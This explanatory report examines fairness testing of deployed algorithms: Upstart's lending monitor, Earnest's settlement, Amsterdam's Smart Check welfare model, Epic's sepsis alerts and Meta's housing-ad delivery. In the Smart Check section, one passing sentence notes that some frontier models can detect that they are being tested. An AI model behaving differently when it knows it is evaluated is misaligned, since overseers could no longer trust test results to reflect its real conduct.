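Both models improved the ratio for Black and Hispanic applicants. Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90, but Model 2 apparently did not. Relman Colfax concluded that Model 2 was probably a viable alternative and that Model 4 lost too much accuracy. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would have gained directly from either model, while its lenders and investors would have made less profit.

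The profit estimates assume that the existing model predicts every risk correctly, which the monitor knew to be false. In a check on borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, the model had predicted too many defaults. No one knew how rejected applicants would have performed, either. A model learns only from actual loans, so when a lender wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, the error never appears in the data.

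Other tests supported Model 2, which was as good as the existing model at identifying who would default. In another experiment, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that a modest loss of accuracy in development may largely disappear in use. The evidence is limited, though, because the monitor had used some later data to choose the alternative's variables.

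Upstart never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2. It updated its own model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, finished the analysis, and Relman Colfax did not want to recommend an alternative to an outdated model. The monitor instead asked Upstart to apply the same method to future versions. The reports contain no suggestion that Upstart made the update to avoid the recommendation, and a lender has good reasons to keep its model current. Still, by the time the monitor published its analysis of alternatives, almost two years after its appointment, the analysis no longer applied to the model in use.

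Upstart's arrangement with the Bureau ended because of a similar problem. A second no-action letter, from November 2020, required the company to test for adverse impact, research less discriminatory approaches and report significant changes to the model in advance. In April 2022 Upstart announced that it wanted to add many new variables. The Bureau needed time to review them, so Upstart asked to end the letter and could again change its model without approval (CFPB, 2022). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) reports that Upstart said it needed to respond promptly to market changes. The Bureau's termination order also addressed the risk that the public would misconstrue the letter.

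### Upstart's objection and the impasse

Upstart argued that the uncertainty interval was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. Upstart compares two models by testing both on the same parts of the data and looking at the difference on each part. In an invented example, the existing model has errors of 470, 490, 500, 510 and 530 on five parts, with an average of 500 and a standard error of 10. An alternative has errors of 475, 494, 505, 515 and 536 on the same parts, with an average of 505. The monitor would accept the alternative because its average is within one standard error of 500. Upstart would point out that the alternative is worse on all five parts, by 4 to 6 points, and is almost certainly less accurate.

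Upstart is right on that narrow point. Some parts of the data are harder for any model to predict, and comparing the models part by part removes this shared variation. The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still be too small to matter to the business.

However, the interval is an awkward way to decide what matters, because it depends on how much test results vary, not on how much money anyone would lose. The monitor calculated that if Upstart split the data into 15 parts instead of five, the interval would shrink to about 5 points, even though the business would be the same. Model 2 would still have qualified, but narrowly.

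Upstart also said that, unlike a traditional bank, it depended on capital from lenders and investors who cared a great deal about accuracy. A 3.6% fall in expected profit partly supports this argument. Upstart typically looks for a gain of at least one point before it updates its model, which suggests that it considers gains much smaller than 4.8 points worthwhile. But some lenders accept a drop of up to 5% on common measures of accuracy when they look for fairer models, and Model 2 was no worse at predicting default.

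No court or agency had set a numerical limit. Under the official commentary on the federal lending rules, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Relman Colfax thought a court might well accept its approach, but conceded that it could instead require an alternative to be as accurate as the existing model.

The parties were still at an impasse in Relman Colfax's final report (2024). Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It tested for disparities before every update and searched for alternatives when a ratio fell below the 0.90 threshold. But it would not accept the monitor's standard for choosing an alternative. At the start of the monitorship, Relman Colfax had reported that Upstart agreed to adopt its recommendations for the term of the agreement, but Relman Colfax did not describe the refusal as a breach.

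The disagreement affects whether the other testing makes any difference. Developers tune a model to score as well as possible on their chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will often score slightly worse. A lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt one, and Relman Colfax warned that even an elaborate testing protocol could then become "window-dressing". Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor had not verified this.

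Upstart also proposed charging disadvantaged applicants lower interest rates and identifying them partly by neighbourhood. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the proposal but expressed no view on its merits.

### Earnest and the tests nobody ran

Upstart ran its tests but argued about what they required. Another lender, Earnest Operations, did not test its models for disparate impact at all, according to Massachusetts. Its Compliance Officer also never received the certificates that company policy required. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle the state's case.

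The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged several other gaps between Earnest's policies and its practice. Earnest's policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. But until 2018, individual underwriters could override the model on both approval and price, for example by giving a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice of recording them. In internal messages, staff discussed underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments.

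Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models for refinancing student loans used the *cohort default rate*, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The state said this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest later designed another model at least partly to replicate the refinancing model's decisions, so earlier judgements could carry over into a new product.

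According to the state, the letters that explained refusals were also unreliable. Staff chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out educational factors, although the models used them. If the true reason was missing, staff picked another. An auditor who read the letters would therefore have found a plausible reason for each refusal, though some of those reasons were wrong.

The settlement bans use of the cohort default rate and requires annual fair lending tests, with extra tests after events such as a model update. Earnest must keep the inputs, prediction and outcome for each application, which would let someone else recheck its decisions. The settlement does not set a minimum ratio or specify how much accuracy Earnest should give up for a fairer model. If the tests reveal a disparity, Earnest and the state could have the same dispute that Upstart had with its monitor.

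### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Much of this argument rested on a federal rule that has since changed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB published a new version on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the rule now states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, or use a neutral criterion as a proxy if they designed or applied it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging a protected group.

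The Bureau's main argument is that the Act, unlike some other anti-discrimination laws, contains no language providing for disparate impact, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The Bureau also notes, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), that the Supreme Court has not held that such claims are available under every anti-discrimination law. Winthrop & Weinstine, another law firm, expects that the change could reduce banks' compliance costs and legal risk. The Upstart dispute lends some support to the practical case for the change, since a lender could work with expert monitors for three years and still not know what the law required. Relman Colfax drew the opposite conclusion from that uncertainty and asked regulators for clearer guidance on alternatives.

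Opponents rely on the Act's history. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) argues that Congress, courts and regulators, including the CFPB under three earlier administrations, had consistently accepted disparate impact for 50 years. It links the change to a 2025 executive order that told agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The Bureau adopted its proposal unchanged, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

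There is also the practical objection that a lender can satisfy the new rule by showing it did not intend to discriminate, so most of the disparities Relman Colfax measured would raise no question under the Act. The monitor's search for proxies remains relevant, although it tested the effects of variables and not anyone's intent. If the Bureau's reading is correct, the Act no longer gives a lender making personal loans a reason to look for a model like Model 2.

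The courts may not accept that reading. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes the outcome as unclear. When the Bureau issued the rule, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted that state attorneys general or consumer groups would sue and that the litigation could take years.

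Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws, according to Cooley. American Banker names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. But the Earnest settlement shows that state claims may depend partly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest broke that Act each time it used the cohort default rate, and thereby also broke the state's consumer protection law. That argument is weaker if the Act does not cover disparate impact. The state also alleged that using the variable was discriminatory and an unfair business practice under its own law, and the new federal rule does not remove that claim. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on either argument.

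## Test results that did not hold once the system was in use

The city of Amsterdam chose a fairness test for its welfare model, Smart Check, and adjusted the model until it passed. When the city tried Smart Check on real applicants in 2023, the model was biased again, this time against different people. Researchers at one health system also found that a sepsis alert used in hundreds of American hospitals was much less accurate than its developer had reported. There is no sign that anyone falsified a test in either case.

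### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

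The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay it back. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a recent scandal, in which the national government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over it in 2021.

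Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs. It calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs, such as postcodes, that might stand in for them.

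Smart Check's paperwork was thorough. Its public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of data protection, human rights and the use of AI. It also describes human review of flagged cases, in which one employee confirms that a case deserves investigation, another investigates and a third decides. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

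In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs but continued the experiment.

### A trial without consequences

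Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which had known outcomes but mostly concerned people whom somebody had already found suspicious. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the existing process flagged only about 7% of the people it covered.

The city then tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The trial was much like a *shadow run*, in which an organisation runs a system on live cases without letting the output affect anyone.

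The results arrived in May 2022, the month the city published *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), its guide to avoiding biased AI. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

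The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace a manual process. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

### Four ways to count the same mistakes

Amsterdam had to define "more likely to wrongly flag". Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained figures for the first model covering four possible definitions.

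| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. An official who wanted to defend the model could have accurately quoted the last measure alone.

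The city chose the second measure, the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure, the *false discovery rate*, because it thought this gave too much weight to the model's efficiency.

The measures disagree because the groups had different base rates. If 13.70% of all Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged, and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were, then 53% of the Dutch group had nothing to investigate (13.70 ÷ 25.86), which makes the group's base rate 47%. The same calculation gives a base rate of 60% for the non-Dutch group. These rates are much closer to the rate in the training data than to the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so the table may have little bearing on ordinary applicants.

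Let *p* be a group's base rate and *f* its false positive rate (the third row of the table). The false positive share is then *f* × (1 − *p*). If two groups have the same *f* but different *p*, their false positive shares differ unless *f* is zero.

The false discovery rate also depends on *p*. If *t* is the proportion of applications deserving investigation that the model flags, the rate is

*f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*].

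If the city had adjusted the model so that *f* was 30% and *t* was 50% for everyone, honest applicants in both groups would have faced the same risk of being wrongly flagged. But the model would have wrongly flagged 16% of all Dutch applicants and 12% of all non-Dutch applicants, and 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 29% for non-Dutch applicants. The model would have looked biased against Dutch applicants by both of these measures.

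Equalising the city's own measure also has a drawback, because honest applicants in the two groups would face different risks of being flagged. If 15% of each group were wrongly flagged, an honest Dutch applicant would have a 28% chance of a flag (15 ÷ 53) and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance (15 ÷ 40).

A more accurate model can reduce bias by several definitions at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. But as long as base rates differ between groups and the model makes mistakes, it can't eliminate bias by every definition.

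The base rates may also be wrong, because they come from caseworkers' judgements, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the 60% would be too high and some of the model's "correct" flags would be mistakes.

### The reweighted model goes live

To fix the bias, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled "investigation worthy", it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse. This weakened the association in the training data between inputs common among non-Western applicants and the "investigation worthy" label.

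After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as did an existing bias against full-time parents that the city had not looked for. The model was still more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave hard-to-detect biases against smaller groups, such as migrant women. The city went ahead with a live pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, running nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

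Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city had promised fewer investigations, but the number mostly rose, and the investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than before.

A project page from the City of Amsterdam is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two methods. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had no direct basis for its claim of fewer false positives.

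### Why the bias may have changed direction

Nobody has established the cause. Unlike some frontier models, Smart Check could not detect that it was being tested, so the cause must lie in the cases, the people who judged them, the settings or chance.

The model recommended too many investigations because it had learned from data in which about half the cases deserved investigation, and the city then used it on all incoming applications. Suppose that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a problem in the training data, or odds of 1.27 to 1, where the base rate was 50%. If the base rate among ordinary applicants was 7%, the same evidence would give odds of 1.27 × (7 ÷ 93), or a chance of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that the score is a true probability and that only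 the base rate changed, but it shows how a threshold that is reasonable in testing can be far too low in use. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix.

Raising the threshold would not necessarily have fixed the bias. Applicants in the pilot may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so the same inputs predicted different things. The reweighting may also have overcorrected, since weights that balance the errors in one set of cases can overcorrect in another. But that explanation is incomplete, because the bias between men and women also reversed, and the city had not reweighted for sex.

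In the pilot, the model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had been. In both cases, the labels came from city staff, who decided which flags had been mistakes. Part of the pattern might therefore also come from how they judged the applications.

Small numbers could also explain some of it. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher would mean about 98 women. A gap that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated the sexes identically. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, that chance would be under 4%. The city could therefore defend calling the difference between men and women "inconclusive" if the number of wrong flags was small enough.

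The journalists' data cannot settle this. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse Reports' tests and sent back totals for each group. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they led to the same conclusions. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and few governments have allowed this much scrutiny.

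### A pilot that did its job

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, stopped the project that November. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model, but conceded that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed with the decision the following April. The city roughly estimated that Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

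Smart Check's pass was close to accurate. The reweighted model met the city's chosen measure on the test cases, and the approvals rested on a broadly honest record. The live pilot, itself a behavioural check, caught the problem. The city had decided beforehand to measure both bias and effectiveness, and when the results were bad, someone with the authority to stop the system did so. The officials behind Robodebt, by contrast, saw before launch that their averaged debts were wrong and went ahead anyway. Smart Check's pilot presumably harmed some applicants by putting them through needless investigations, but it ended after a few months.

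Stopping did not make the process fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, thought the city had avoided that uncomfortable fact.

The register entry for Smart Check was last edited in September 2025 and now marks the system as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it does not mention what happened in the pilot.

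Rotterdam used a risk score to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The journalists tested it themselves and found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, among others. Rotterdam suspended the system. Amsterdam's tests were imperfect, but they allowed the city to discover its system's failure before outsiders did.

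### Epic's first sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can damage the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to many American hospitals, built a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed and validated the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

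Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested the model on their own patient records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and identified sepsis from clinical criteria and diagnostic codes. The model's AUC was 0.63.

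At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows:

| | Hospitalisations |
|---|---|
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With sepsis that the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| With an alert | 6,971 (18% of all) |
| With an alert and sepsis | 843 (12% of alerts) |

Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Doctors had already noticed sepsis in many of the patients whom the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of the correctly flagged patients had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

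Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up and a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many potential cases as possible. A higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses on the ward. Epic also argued that clinicians might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. That point is fair, and an alert could matter a great deal for those patients. But raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

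The larger difference was in what the two sides had measured. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill differently, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. Singh thought Epic's definition had little clinical value, though he did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

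The first version also used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, the score could rise because of the doctor's own decision, and that rise might then count as a prediction in a test. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which Jenna Wiens and colleagues suspected that the model's data reflected clinicians' suspicions in this way. Such a model can look accurate when tested on old records but give doctors almost no new information.

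The first version of the Epic sepsis model also did worse at centres with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital could not tell from average performance elsewhere how well the alert would work on its own wards.

### The revised model

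Epic released a second version in 2022. It used a different type of model, addressed earlier criticisms of its method and let hospitals retrain the model on their own records. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The new version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Epic's internal figure was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's result broadly held up. The AUC fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions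 made before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis.

False alarms remained common. When each hospital set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest figure, hardly better than the 12% found in 2021, although the original version had caught only a third of cases and the two studies defined sepsis differently. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

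The researchers also had to exclude some of the hardest cases, because Epic advises against relying on the score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Staff could see the alerts during the study, which might have affected whom they tested and treated, and so who met the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

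Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, avoided that problem with a shadow run, in which the retrained model's scores for 198,494 encounters were stored but not shown to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 under the definition hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one used to train the model, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A vendor could truthfully quote any of the three. The number of sepsis cases in the same population ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

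The mix of patients made an even larger difference. About two-thirds of the encounters were with people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. They were easy to rank as low risk, which raised the overall AUC. Under the training definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, which is the more useful figure for a doctor on a ward.

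In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) also ran the second version of the sepsis model silently, but without retraining it, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when judged once per hospitalisation. This fell to 0.62 when its hour-by-hour predictions were judged, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

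The usual way to test a sepsis alert model uses the highest score in the hours before onset for patients who develop sepsis, and the highest score over the whole stay for those who don't. It therefore ignores false alarms that come too early in patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly, so they have less time to set off an alert. Clinicians don't know in advance who will develop sepsis, and have to respond to each alert as it comes.

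Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance, probably because an early false alarm could suppress a later alert that mattered. Retraining on local data might well have improved these results. At the four health systems that had retrained, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over the next 12 hours. Their study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

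## Advertising and recommendation systems: written commitments and what users were shown

A person who isn't shown an advert for a flat doesn't know that Facebook showed it to someone else, and the landlord who paid for it may not know either. Civil rights groups and the US government have each made the company change how it distributes housing adverts. In 2019 Facebook agreed to remove sensitive options from advertisers' menus, but much of the skew in who saw the adverts remained. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, agreed to meet numerical limits on who saw them. The limits had more effect, although outside researchers later found that the adverts also reached fewer people.

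### From the advertiser's audience to the user's screen

An advert reaches people in two stages. In the first, *targeting*, the advertiser describes who may see it, for example all adults near a city, or uploads a list of customers. The budget rarely covers everyone in that audience, so in the second, *delivery*, the platform decides which of them see the advert.

Meta holds an auction each time it has space to fill on somebody's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing adverts:

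total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Meta's software usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an employer bids $5 for a click on a job advert, and Meta predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Leaving ad quality aside, showing the advert is worth 15 cents for a man and 10 cents for a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 12 cents for both, the employer wins every auction for a man and none for a woman. Real auctions have more varied competitors, so the split is seldom this complete. But a modest difference in predicted click rates can still produce a large difference in who sees the advert, even if the employer wanted to reach everyone.

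### What the 2019 settlement left in place

Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups in March 2019. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target people by age, sex or postcode, and Facebook removed other targeting options that described or were closely related to protected characteristics.

A month later, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that delivery could skew an advert's audience even when the advertiser's targeting did not. They bought Facebook adverts with identical, inclusive targeting and varied the content. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. They also ran adverts with images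 so transparent that people saw a blank but software could still read them. Delivery was still skewed, so the cause was probably Facebook's automated prediction of who would be interested rather than viewers' reactions.

The advertiser's budget also affected who saw the ad. If other advertisers will pay more to reach women, an advertiser with a small budget mostly wins auctions to show ads to men. These effects could occur without any option that the settlement had removed.

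The settlement also affected *Lookalike Audiences*, a tool that sits between the two stages. An advertiser could upload a list of existing customers, and Facebook would find similar people. For housing, job and credit adverts, Facebook replaced it with *Special Ad Audiences*, which did the same without considering age, sex or postcode. Sapiezynski and colleagues, in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), tested both tools by uploading lists of people of a single race. From a list of 10,000 Black people, the Lookalike tool produced an audience that contained 61% of a much larger list of Black people and 16% of a comparable list of white people. The Special Ad audience was nearly as skewed. The researchers could check only the people on their own North Carolina lists, probably a minority of each audience, so they called the result suggestive.

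Removing an input has little effect if the remaining inputs carry much of the same information. Suppose half of Black users and a tenth of white users follow certain local pages. If everyone on the uploaded list is Black, about half of the list follows those pages, and the software rates followers as a good match. If it then selects every follower, the new audience includes 50% of Black users and 10% of white users, even though race was never an input. Amsterdam had the same problem when it left nationality out of Smart Check.

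Neither study suggests that Facebook broke the agreement. The company could truthfully report that it had removed the sensitive options, an example of the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe.

### Numerical limits on delivery

The federal government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint covered ad delivery as well as targeting, and alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act. Meta also had to build a new delivery system that satisfied the department, or the case would go to court.

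Meta built the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. It counts *impressions*, the number of times that Meta shows an advert, and compares two proportions for each group of users. The *eligible ratio* is the group's share of all the advertising that Meta showed to the targeted audience over the previous 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the impressions of this particular advert. The *variance* is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

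variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

The sum covers men and women for sex, and Black, Hispanic, white and all other users for race. If men have an eligible ratio of 0.5 and a delivery ratio of 0.4, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. To remove it, Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men.

Once a housing advert is running, VRS measures its variance at intervals and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to bring the two ratios together. The part of VRS that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's race or sex. To measure variance, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

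This definition takes the targeted audience as given, so a landlord who uploaded a list of mostly white customers could reach a mostly white audience and still have a variance of zero.

In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice and Meta agreed on the share of housing adverts that had to stay under each limit. They also appointed the consulting firm Guidehouse to verify the results, and court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026, according to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The figures below come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and cover adverts with more than 1,000 impressions between May and August 2024.

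| Limit on variance | Adverts that had to meet it | Adverts that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for the wider group of adverts with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse recalculated every figure and got the same results as Meta.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guidehouse worked from totals Meta supplied for each advert. If Meta had miscounted the impressions, both calculations would have contained the same error. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and Guidehouse did not run any adverts itself. But it did test Meta's method on artificial data and look for impressions missing from the count, for example because Meta could not estimate the user's race. It concluded that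 these gaps were too small to change the result.

### An outside test of VRS

Imana and colleagues provided the missing behavioural check on Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) by buying adverts as ordinary customers. They ran each advert once with VRS and once without, spending $20 on each 24-hour run. Declaring an advert as housing switches VRS on. Because Meta may reject housing adverts that the buyer has not declared, the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They tested each of the six adverts separately for race and sex, using three audiences for each test, which produced 36 pairs of runs.

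VRS reduced the skew by race, bringing the variance from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. It had less skew to correct by sex, because the variance was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 adverts.

Meta does not disclose the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them using the average delivery ratio of all their VRS adverts. This may make VRS look somewhat better than it is, because the adverts will lie fairly close to their own average. If VRS pushed every advert towards the wrong mix, the test would not reveal it. Still, VRS delivered adverts as different as those for golf and hair products to similar audiences, which is strong evidence that it works roughly as Meta described.

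With VRS on, the adverts also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. For the hair product, which Meta would otherwise have shown disproportionately to Black women, both groups being compared saw less of the advert in four of six pairs. Part of the improvement in equality therefore came from *levelling down*, in which the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

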